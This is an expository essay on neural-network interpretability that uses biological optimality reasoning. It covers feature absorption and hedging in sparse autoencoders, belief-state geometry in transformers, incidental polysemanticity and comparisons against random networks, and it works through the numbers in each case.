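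A simplified linear example shows how an extra correction can lower the loss. Suppose one unit has to reproduce two independent inputs, each with an average square of 1. It can transmit only one weighted sum of them, so the best possible squared error is 1. Now add 0.2 of each input to the other's target. The new target scales the sum of the inputs by 1.2 and their difference by 0.8, so a unit that transmits the sum leaves an error of 0.8², or 0.64. This unit appears to represent both inputs because it weights them equally, but it still transmits only their sum. The error is lower because the sum now accounts for more of the target.

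The researchers separated the ReLU term from the mixing term and varied the mixing term. For small amounts of mixing, the loss fell almost linearly as the mixing increased. With no mixing, the network no longer beat the solution that ignores half the inputs. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space that the mixing matrix made most valuable, as the linear example suggests.

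The original interpretation could still have been right if mixing had helped training find a clever solution that also worked without mixing. To test this, the researchers trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on the corrected target. Its loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple solution, and further training did not bring it below that level. The learned solution therefore depended on the flaw in the target.

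The 50 neurons can still share the work. In a later experiment, researchers removed the side path and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. It then handled all 100 inputs about equally well. The exponent affects which errors are worth accepting. Suppose a network can either handle one input perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring an input gives the lower total. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and about 0.82, so sharing gives the lower total. The architecture allowed shared computation all along, so its absence under squared error was due to the objective, not a missing constraint.

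### Sparse autoencoders and true features

A researcher can also describe the loss correctly and be wrong about which solution minimizes it. Sparse autoencoders are a common case. Interpretability researchers train these small networks to break a language model's internal activity into recognizable features. An encoder converts the activity into a list of units called latents, most of which should be zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activity from the active ones. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activation. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one feature that the language model uses, but neither term measures this.

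*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a sparsity objective can favor a solution other than the true features. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without the feature for "starts with S". An autoencoder that learned both true features would need two active latents for this word. It can use just one if it builds the S direction into the latent for "short" and turns the general S latent off. The general latent then appears to mean "starts with S" but has an unexplained exception.

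Their proof compares the two solutions within a family of weights that runs from no absorption to full absorption. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and only the general one occurs with probability p₁₀, the average activation falls from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ to p₁₁ + p₁₀ across the family, while reconstruction stays perfect. In their toy experiment, the general feature occurred in 25% of examples and the specific one in 5%, so the average activation is 0.30 for the true features and 0.25 for the absorbed ones.

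The proof allows the decoder's directions to change length, but many autoencoders fix them at length 1. Otherwise, training can lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. With fixed lengths, the absorbing latent has to be √2 times as active, and the absorbed solution scores 0.27, which is still better than the true features' score. One better solution is enough to show that the true features are not the optimum. The proof doesn't establish that full absorption is the best possible solution, because it covers only one family of weights.

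In the toy experiment, the autoencoder recovered all four true features when they occurred independently. It absorbed a feature only when that feature depended on another. Both cases used the same number of latents, so too few latents or a general failure of training are unlikely to have caused the absorption.

There is no list of a language model's true features to compare against, so Chanin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect words' first letters from the model's activity and used them as a reference. In one autoencoder, the latent that normally responded to words starting with S did not activate on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. When they removed the S direction from the specific latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested,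 and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Making the autoencoder narrower causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied autoencoders with fewer latents than features. If the features are correlated, a latent can reduce reconstruction error by mixing part of a second feature into the first. The paper's simplest case has one latent and two orthogonal features. The first feature occurs alone in 30% of examples and with the second in 10%.

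A latent that represents only the first feature misses the second whenever it occurs, which gives an average error of 0.1. If the latent instead points at an angle θ from the first feature towards the second, and the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the average error is 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ). This is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.070, so the best latent is a mixture of the two features and corresponds to neither.

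| Case | True features | Learned features | Part of the loss responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, two latents | 0.30 | 0.25, or 0.27 with fixed decoder lengths | Sparsity penalty |
| Hedging, one latent | 0.100 | 0.070 | Reconstruction error |

A researcher can tell absorption from hedging by changing the sparsity penalty and the autoencoder's width. Raising the penalty encourages absorption. It removed hedging in an experiment with two weakly correlated features that could each occur alone, but not when one feature depended on the other or when the features tended to occur separately. Widening the autoencoder reduces hedging but increases absorption. Chanin and colleagues tried autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on two language models, and even the widest showed some hedging.

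Hedging depends on a limited number of latents as well as an objective that rewards mixing, since combining the features would improve the objective less if the autoencoder had room for both. But even with only one latent available, the researcher who expected it to represent one true feature was wrong about the optimum.

Changing the objective can reduce one problem but worsen another. Matryoshka autoencoders add the losses of several nested groups of latents, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the activity on their own. This discourages absorption, but the smallest groups behave like very narrow autoencoders and hedge more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that adjusting the weight on each group's loss gave a better balance between absorption and hedging, although both remained.

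## Checking for missing constraints

When no setting of a network's weights produces the derived optimum, the optimality model left out a constraint. Identifying that constraint is harder, because researchers can usually think of several that would explain the same mismatch. A proposed constraint is more credible if there is independent evidence for it, such as the network's code, if it correctly predicts something besides the mismatch, and if removing it makes the mismatch disappear.

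The cap on the two-weight network meets all of these conditions. The researcher can find the cap's value, 0.949, in the training program and use it to predict what the network will do on other tasks. With a target slope of 0.5, the cap doesn't bind and the slope should be exactly 0.5, whereas a weight decay of 0.1 would leave it at 0.4. With a target of 2, the capped network should still stop at 0.9, while weight decay would let it reach 1.9. Raising the cap above 1 removes the original mismatch, but should change nothing when the target is 0.5. Testing the higher cap with a target of 0.5 is a useful control because lifting a constraint often changes something else too, as widening a network does.

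### An optimal predictor for three hidden states

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a constraint of this kind in transformers trained on a task with a known best solution. The training sequences came from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. Their process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own token (0, 1 or 2). At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability α and each of the other tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the resulting state's token 60% of the time.

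To predict the next token as well as possible, a predictor has to keep track of how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far. These three probabilities are its belief, η. When token z arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT^(z) / (ηT^(z)**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T^(z) is the probability of moving from one particular state to another and emitting z. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of z. The starting belief is π, the long-run share of time spent in each state, which in Mess3 is one third for every state.

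Suppose every token is 0, and let p be the probability of the state that favours 0. The state may change before the next token, which turns p into q = 0.15 + 0.55p. Another 0 is three times as likely from that state as from either of the others, so the new probability is 3q/(1 + 2q). Starting from one third, p rises to 0.60, 0.73 and 0.79, and settles at 0.82.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, so researchers can plot the belief for every possible sequence. For Mess3, the points form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) showed that a linear map can recover such belief patterns from the residual stream, the activations that each part of a transformer reads from and adds to. The optimal beliefs are therefore present in the trained network, but a transformer cannot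 easily compute them the way Bayes' rule suggests.

### Adding up separate tokens

Bayes' rule is recursive, because the belief after the third token depends on the belief after the second. A single attention layer processes all positions at the same time, so it can't use the beliefs from earlier positions. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of the value vectors for the tokens so far. Each value vector depends on the token and its position. The attention weights are never negative and add up to 1.

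Piotrowski and colleagues therefore modified the update to treat each token separately. Their constrained rule takes the change that each token would make to the belief if it were the only one, and adds these changes together:

r = π + Σ [P(state now | token n steps back) − π], summed over all the tokens so far

The conditional probability of the hidden states, given token z n steps back, is πT^(z)Tⁿ/(πT^(z)**1**). The matrix T is the sum of the three token matrices and describes how the hidden state moves when the tokens are unobserved. In Mess3, each step of T multiplies any deviation from one third by 1 − 3x, or 0.55. A single 0 raises the probability of its state by 0.267, so adding the contributions from a run of zeros gives 0.333 + 0.267 × (1 + 0.55 + 0.55² + …).

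| Zeros so far | Full Bayesian belief | Constrained rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The rules diverge after the first token because a predictor that already favours the state associated with 0 gives another 0 a higher probability, so seeing one should change the belief less. Under Bayes' rule, the increase from each new 0 falls from 0.267 to 0.255 and 0.234, and eventually to 0.218. Under the constrained rule, it is 0.267 every time because the rule treats each token as independent evidence. The constrained rule can also give a result that is not a valid probability. With α = 0.7, a long run of zeros would bring it to 1.15.

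These numbers follow the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text uses a shorthand that normalizes each row of the token matrix separately, which ignores what the token reveals about the previous state. Taken literally, the shorthand gives 0.52, 0.63 and 0.68, with a limit of 0.75. For Mess3, the two versions produce the same shape at different sizes. Piotrowski and colleagues compared shapes only up to a linear map, so the difference in size does not affect their results.

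### Before and after the MLP

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer for each setting of x and α on about 15 million tokens. The layer consisted of attention followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. They trained without weight decay, so weight decay cannot have shifted the optimum. They then recorded the activity for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens.

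With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back, as the constrained rule requires. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, that pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The activations after attention formed a fractal that resembled the constrained rule's and clearly differed from the Bayesian one, but after the MLP they resembled the Bayesian one. Since the MLP cannot combine information from different positions, it must have stretched and compressed the first pattern into the second.

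Examining only the final activity would therefore have revealed no mismatch. But a researcher who expected Bayesian beliefs directly after attention would have found a structural mismatch there, and might have blamed poor training.

The researchers noticed how the attention weights decayed before they worked out the full theory, and used the observation to develop it, so the decay does not count as a new prediction. The lengths of the value vectors are stronger evidence. The theory specifies only the product of an attention weight and a value vector, so a token that receives more attention needs a shorter vector. In the trained networks, the second position attended unusually strongly to the first token, and the first token's value vector was correspondingly short.

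The shapes matched closely only for α between about 0.2 and 0.6. For the first two positions, the theory predicted the wrong sign for the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before attention, and the researchers do not know why. The comparison also relies mainly on two-dimensional plots. In the network with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, two dimensions captured 89% of the variation after attention but only 77% after the MLP.

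Requiring contributions to add also leaves more than one possible rule. Neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, so an additive rule can do better by giving older tokens less weight. The Kalman filter, a standard calculation, finds the additive rule with the smallest average squared error in the state probabilities. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, its weights are multiplied by about 0.47 for each step back, instead of 0.55, and the rule reaches 0.81 after a long run of zeros, close to the Bayesian 0.82. An attention head could produce that decay just as easily.

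The constraint therefore explains why attention does not produce Bayesian beliefs, but not why the network counts each token at full strength. This may be because the MLP can correct the sum afterwards, so the best additive rule has no advantage. Piotrowski and colleagues say that further investigation is needed into why gradient descent arrives at this solution.

### Adding a second attention head

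Their most convincing test concerned a different constraint, that attention weights cannot be negative. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. With x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state. Observing a 0 makes its state more likely now, less likely one step later and more likely again after two. If α is 0.6, the token's contribution to the belief over successive steps should be 0.267, −0.133, 0.067 and −0.033. One attention head cannot produce this sequence, because each token has a single value vector and positive weights cannot reverse its direction.

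Two heads can together produce attention that alternates in sign with distance if their value vectors point in opposite directions and they attend to alternate distances. In experiments at settings where the theory predicts this pattern, networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads matched the theory, and their combined attention alternated in sign.

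The evidence for this constraint is independent of the failed prediction. Attention weights come from exponentials, which are always positive, so the constraint follows from the architecture. The theory also predicts when the constraint should matter, and adding a second head removed the mismatch. But the extra head adds parameters, which might have helped anyway. One way to check is to train a network with x below 1/3, where a second head should make little difference if the constraint caused the mismatch.

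Lifting the requirement to add contributions would take a different architecture, such as a recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next and so can update a belief step by step. Piotrowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found the Bayesian geometry in recurrent networks. If parallel processing causes the constrained fractal, a recurrent network trained on the same sequences should be able to reach the Bayesian geometry without forming that fractal first.

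### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

Besides absorption and hedging, a constraint on the encoder also makes sparse autoencoders miss the true features. The standard encoder multiplies the input by a matrix and applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to each latent. Sparse coding, a slower method, solves a separate optimization problem for each input to find the best code, meaning which latents are active and how strongly. The amortization gap is the difference between the standard encoder's codes and these best codes. It is called amortization because the encoder is optimized once, during training, and then reused for every input.

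*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder must have an amortisation gap if there are more features than dimensions and the inputs can combine two or more features. This holds even when the inputs contain enough information to recover the correct codes.

For example, suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two of them are active at once, always with positive strength. Every point in the plane then has exactly one correct code. The latent for the first feature should not change when the second or third feature is added, so its encoder direction has to be perpendicular to both. No direction in the plane is, so the encoder will make mistakes however long it trains.

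An encoder with one hidden layer can solve this case exactly. It computes one linear function that ignores the second feature and another that ignores the third, then takes the larger of the two, or zero if both are negative.

As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. A measured gap could come from a missing constraint, an optimization failure or both. Adding a hidden layer tests for a missing constraint, and training the original encoder further tests for an optimization failure.

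O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. When they supplied the true feature directions, adding a hidden layer to the encoder raised the score by nearly 10%, and sparse coding, which optimizes each code separately, did best. When the methods also had to learn the directions, the hidden layer improved the codes only slightly, but sparse coding still scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Its advantage was larger where, according to the theory of sparse signals, the true codes are recoverable. This pattern supports the constraint, because a better encoder can help only when the true codes can be recovered.

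The results for GPT-2, a language model, were less clear. The standard encoder had a relative reconstruction error of 0.061 with about 36 active latents per input. An encoder with a hidden layer did better on both measures, with an error of 0.055 and about 31 active latents. Optimizing each code separately should have done at least as well, but its error was 0.070. It effectively used only about 19 latents, which makes the errors hard to compare, and the researchers suspect that they trained it poorly. A method without the constraint can do worse if it is poorly optimized, so a failure to improve after removing a constraint doesn't show that the constraint was harmless.

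### What a mother wasp can know

A constraint can also limit information. Biologists have studied this in wasps whose offspring mate where they hatch, before the daughters disperse. If one mother laid all the eggs there, her sons compete only with each other for mates, so she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters. The more mothers share the site, the more sons each should produce. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the version that Herre derived for fig wasps, which lay their eggs inside figs. When n mothers share a fig, the best proportion of sons is

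(n − 1)/n × ½ × (4h − 2)/(4h − 1)

where h is the harmonic mean of the number of mothers per fig. If h is 2, the optimum is 21% for two mothers and 29% for three.

A mother can follow this formula only if she knows how many other mothers share the fig. If she cannot tell, the optimum is a fixed proportion of sons suited to the average number of mothers. If she doesn't know whether she is laying more or fewer eggs than the others, the best brood contains fewer sons than the formula predicts. A wasp that misses the original optimum might therefore be doing the best she can with what she knows.

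There is fairly direct evidence for such a limit in *Nasonia vitripennis*, the parasitic wasp whose sex ratios Orzack found to fit the simple prediction poorly. Biologists had usually assumed that mothers respond to the presence of other females. Shuker and West (2004), in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, found that mothers respond mainly to eggs laid by other females, and less to the females themselves. A model in which each mother knows exactly how many rivals she has is therefore wrong about her information.

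Later work used this kind of detail to make new predictions. *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps* (Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues) found that the sex ratios of wild *Nasonia* followed each mother's share of the eggs on a host. *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition* (Shuker, Pen and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to mothers who use different hosts at different times. The revised model's predictions were right in direction, but it did not pass a quantitative test.

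In fig wasps, the case for an information limit is weaker. Greeff and Kjellberg report that the proportion of sons is on average 0.015 too low in figs with two mothers and 0.043 too low in figs with three. Ignorance about relative egg numbers would lower the proportion, but Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven possible explanations and consider only four unlikely.

Another is that biologists count adult wasps, while the theory is about eggs. In one species, about 23% of male larvae die, compared with less than 7% of female larvae. If mothers laid exactly 21% sons, about 18% of the adults would be male, and that difference is twice the average gap for two mothers. In another species, however, female larvae are more likely to die.

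Fig wasps may also need less information than the formula suggests. Mothers in several species lay mostly male eggs first, then mostly female eggs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mother lays 18 sons and then daughters until the fig is full. A lone mother with room for 180 eggs produces 10% sons. Two mothers sharing that space equally each produce 20%, even if neither notices the other. Wang, Sun, He and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, attribute the rise in the proportion of sons to this kind of interference rather than to a response by the mothers.

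This cannot be the whole explanation for every species. In experiments on two species, a mother laid more sons when she shared a fig with females that could not reproduce. Greeff and Kjellberg report that in one of these species, the first mother responded to a second who arrived within half an hour, but not to one who arrived four hours later. Varying the delay comes close to lifting the constraint, because it changes what the mother can find out in time without changing the number of mothers.

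### Constraints on form and on adaptation

Maynard Smith treated constraints as part of an optimality model, and Stephens and Krebs took a similar view in their work on foraging. A bird may choose a poor food source over a rich one because it cannot see the difference. Once the biologist adds this limit to the model, the bird's choice is optimal. Stephens and Krebs concluded that without a hypothesis about good design, nobody would have a basis for proposing a constraint.

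Amundson replies in *Two Concepts of Constraint* that this is true only of constraints on adaptation, which prevent an organism from being better adapted than it is. Constraints on form limit which bodies development can produce, whether or not other bodies would be better. Biologists can discover these limits by studying how embryos grow, without first working out what would be optimal.

Amundson's example is the arrangement of leaves around a stem, which in many plants follows the Fibonacci series, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The biologist Mitchison explained the pattern by how plants grow: a new leaf cannot form too close to the existing leaves or the growing tip. His explanation does not depend on leaves needing sunlight. Another biologist, Niklas, simulated how much light plants with different leaf patterns would catch. Some patterns caught less light, but changes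 in the spacing or tilt of the leaves could make up for the loss. Niklas therefore denied that the pattern was a developmental constraint in the strict sense. Amundson replies that it is still a constraint on form, because the plant cannot change it, even if it does the plant no harm.

An attention layer has to add up contributions, and this constraint resembles the leaf pattern. The architecture imposes it, but the MLP can largely compensate for it, much as leaf tilt does for the plant. Even without the MLP's correction, the loss might increase only slightly. After a long run of zeros, a network that treated the constrained sum as its belief would give the next 0 a probability of 46% instead of 44%, which would add only about 0.001 to its expected loss at that point. The structural gap after attention can therefore be real even when the loss gap is tiny.

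Attention weights cannot be negative, which also limits form in every transformer of this kind. This limit does not worsen the predictions of a network with one head at x = 0.15, because all the weights it needs are positive, but it does worsen them at x = 0.5. The task determines whether a constraint on form is also a constraint on adaptation, so a researcher cannot infer from the architecture alone that predictions will be worse. A low loss also does not show that the architecture imposed no limits.

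Amundson describes a thought experiment by the biologist Alberch that helps to separate the two influences. Animals breed for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible. The missing body forms should appear if selection had eliminated them, but not if development cannot produce them. The closest equivalent for a network is to examine it before training. Its attention weights are already non-negative, but there is no reason for them to fall by a factor of 0.55 per step. That decay requires training on sequences whose hidden state persists to just that degree.

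A constraint and an optimality argument can therefore both help explain the same feature. The decay depends on both the architecture and the task, for example, while the architecture alone explains why no attention weight is negative. When a constraint leaves the network only one possibility, the feature would appear under any loss, so its usefulness does not explain why it is there.

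## Checking for causes unrelated to performance

A feature can also appear without being useful or unavoidable. It may make the network worse, or it may leave the loss unchanged, as the uneven split between the two weights did. It may also be a by-product of something useful, like the spaces between the arches in St Mark's. Researchers can test for these possibilities by looking for the feature in an untrained network, retraining on the same task from other starting weights, removing the pressure thought to produce the feature, or suppressing the feature and measuring the loss.

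If suppressing the feature lowers the loss, the feature was harmful. If the loss stays the same, the feature didn't affect the objective. A by-product is harder to recognize, because suppressing it may also damage the useful thing it comes with, which raises the loss just as if the by-product itself were useful.

### A by-product with a proof

Sometimes a by-product follows mathematically from the useful trait. Suppose a cell has to respond to the quality of the molecules around it, such as how tightly they bind, and ignore how many there are. The simplest solution is to respond to their average quality. A hundred molecules of quality 10 then give a response of 10, and a hundred of quality 6 give a response of 6. Together they give 8. The by-product is that the weaker molecules reduce the response to the stronger ones, even though they activate the cell on their own.

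Other solutions have the same weakness. If the cell's response does not depend on the number of molecules, adding more molecules of quality 10 must leave the response at 10. If the response also rises with the quality of each molecule, replacing the added molecules with worse ones must lower the response below 10. A biologist who evolved such biochemical networks in a simulation would therefore find this blocking in every network that solved the task exactly, even though selection never favoured it.

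Removing the pressure would be misleading in this case. Cells that no longer had to ignore numbers could add up the qualities instead of averaging them, so the blocking would disappear. The biologist might then wrongly conclude that selection had favoured the blocking. Researchers can seldom derive a by-product of a trained network this neatly, but they can look for a network that has the useful feature without the supposed by-product, since one example is enough to show that the two can be separated.

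### When sharing a neuron is optimal

The main test case in interpretability is polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. The usual explanation is that a network with more features than neurons performs better by sharing neurons than by ignoring some features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and evidence for this explanation.

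Suppose a network has one neuron for two features, and each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs with a value of 1. The network can represent the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, and recover each with a ReLU unit that responds to only one sign. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. The squared error is then 2, but this happens for only one input in 10,000, so the average error is 0.0002. Ignoring one feature would give an average error of 0.01, which is fifty times as large. The two average errors would be equal if each feature were present half the time.

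*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as a problem of allocating capacity. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ (w_i · w_j)², summed over all features j, including i

where w_i is the direction that represents the feature. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features that point in opposite directions along the same line have a capacity of ½ each. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of neurons.

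In a simplified model with independent features, the best allocation of dimensions depends on the features' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average square. Every feature gets a whole dimension or none if the kurtosis is below 3, its value for a bell curve, but features of middling importance can get a fraction of a dimension if it is above 3. A feature that is present a fraction p of the time, with a value of 1 or −1 equally often, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing dimensions can be optimal in this model if such features are present less than a third of the time.

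### Sharing with neurons to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can also end up shared when there are enough for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small network that has to reproduce its input. The input contains exactly one of n features, and the network passes it through m neurons, where m is at least n. Each feature has an encoding W_i, a list of m weights that connect it to the neurons. The network uses the same weights to read the features back, followed by a ReLU. The loss is

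L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁]

The first term is smallest when each encoding has length 1. The second penalizes interference, which occurs when two encodings point in similar directions. The third sums the absolute values of the weights and favours encodings with few nonzero weights.

Two features can share a neuron without raising this loss. If one has a weight of 1 on the neuron and the other a weight of −1, the product of their encodings is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the penalty is the same as if each had its own neuron. The derived optimum therefore includes networks with many shared neurons and networks with none, and the loss does not determine which kind training will reach.

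The random starting weights connect every feature to every neuron, some more strongly than others. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same fixed rate. Ignoring interference, a weight grows only if its size exceeds the threshold

θ = λ / (1 − ‖W_i‖²)

The length of the encoding soon settles close to 1, where the two forces nearly balance. The threshold is then about equal to the average size of the remaining weights, with larger weights counting for more. Weights below the threshold shrink to zero, which raises the threshold above other weights. It is about 0.1 for an encoding with 100 weights of about 0.1, and about 0.5 by the time only four weights of about 0.5 remain. Eventually one neuron is left, usually the one with the largest starting weight. This takes time proportional to 1/λ.

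Two features collide if they have their largest starting weights on the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, there is no interference and both features keep it. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

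n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × ½ ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, 16 in a network with 1,024 and 4 in a network with 4,096. When the researchers trained networks across this range, the number of shared neurons fell with width as predicted, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. By the formula, the expected number falls below one only in networks with more than about 16,000 neurons.

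Lecomte and colleagues' theory is incomplete, since they argued only informally about how interference affects the competition between neurons. They also acknowledged that few modern networks use this penalty. But they found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the effect does not depend on one choice of regularization.

A more serious limitation is that the training inputs never contain two features at once. Two features on the same neuron would cancel if they occurred together, as in the earlier example. One reader of the report predicted that sharing would become much rarer if features occurred together often enough. The researchers agreed that the result was sensitive to this assumption, but thought the assumption was fairly realistic because most unrelated features seldom occur together. If features occur together only occasionally, sharing is slightly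 harmful. Training might still fail to undo the sharing because the penalty holds the unused weights at zero, in which case the same accident of initialization would have caused an optimization failure.

### Distinguishing the sources of mixed responses

Neurons can also respond to several features even when no features share dimensions. If the small network had no penalty, a researcher could rotate all its encodings together without changing any output, because the outputs depend only on the encodings' lengths and the angles between them. A neuron responds to a single feature only if the encodings line up with the neurons, and almost no rotation does this. Counting the possible responses gives a similar result. With ten features that either activate a neuron or do not, there are 10 ways to respond to exactly one feature and 1,013 ways to respond to several. As with the solution volumes discussed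 for neural collapse, we would expect mixed responses if nothing favours responses to a single feature.

After such a rotation the features are still at right angles, so the network is not in superposition even if every neuron is polysemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* corrects the common assumption that the two are the same.

Two features can end up on opposite sides of one neuron because the network is short of dimensions, as often happens in toy networks, or because of a collision, so the pair alone does not identify the cause. Unused neurons help distinguish the two. If a network with 256 features and 256 neurons has 64 neurons that each represent two features, the other 128 features have a neuron each, which leaves 64 neurons unused. If a shortage of neurons had caused the sharing, the network would have used those 64.

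Widening the network gives a stronger test:

| Source of mixed responses | As many neurons as features | Twice as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Features no longer overlap | No further change |
| Chance collisions | About a quarter of the neurons are shared | The number of shared neurons halves |
| Rotated features | Mixed responses remain, with features at right angles | Mixed responses remain |

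Shi and colleagues describe a controlled experiment that matches the first row, in which Stevinson and colleagues gave a network as many dimensions as there were classes to distinguish. The class directions it learned were at right angles. Changing the seed is less helpful because, if all features are equally important, a new seed will change which ones share a neuron whether the cause is a shortage or a collision.

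In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Kong and colleagues split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. This reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where neurons had represented the most features. Sharing neurons between features therefore probably reduced accuracy in those networks, which suggests a shortage of neurons rather than harmless collisions. But splitting also makes a network wider, which could improve accuracy for other reasons.

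Shi and colleagues conclude that Lecomte and colleagues established their mechanism in stylized settings and observed it in trained models, but that researchers cannot identify the cause of polysemantic responses from the responses alone. Nobody has measured how much of a trained network's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of dimensions, from rotation or from other causes. The optimality explanation is therefore a reasonable working hypothesis for a large language model, but finding a polysemantic neuron does not confirm it.

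The features may also be more related than they look. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may be detecting the word "bank". Before explaining why such a neuron combines two concepts, a researcher should test it on other words for the same concepts.

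### Untrained networks as a baseline

If a feature is already present before training, its usefulness cannot explain how it first arose. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with itself before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent meaning.

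They trained autoencoders on all these models and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of what activated each latent, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a passage activated that latent. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

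The latents still differed in a way that these scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models. It tended to be lower in random models, whose latents did not become more complex with depth. Many of these latents seem to have detected just one or a few tokens.

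One possible reason is that language already has a sparse structure, since most words are absent from any given sentence, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks add sparse structure themselves, but do not settle the question. Either way, the fact that a latent is easy to describe is weak evidence that training favoured it. The rise in entropy with depth is better evidence of learning.

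The comparison may differ for other models and data. Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers by their description scores. On chess games, autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Random baselines also help test the interpretability method. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values, and it scored nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder on several common evaluations. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a network formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

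A feature that passes the baseline test may still have a cause unrelated to performance. In the collision model, every untrained neuron responds weakly to every feature, and the clear pairs emerge only during training. Conversely, a feature present from the start may have survived training because it lowers the loss. The baseline shows whether training created a feature, but the researcher needs another test to find out whether it helps.

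### Suppression during and after training

Researchers often switch off a neuron in a trained network to find out whether it matters. This measures how much the finished network depends on the neuron, not whether training without it would have produced a worse network. In the collision model, switching off an ordinary neuron loses one feature and adds 1 to the total squared error, while switching off a shared neuron loses two features and adds 2. The shared neuron therefore looks twice as valuable, although a network with separate neurons would have done equally well.

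Preventing a feature from forming during training shows whether the network's performance depends on it. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes image classifiers with neurons that respond very strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers stopped these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem important. Saphra suggests that such a feature may be vestigial, meaning that it developed early and is no longer important, or may even be making performance worse.

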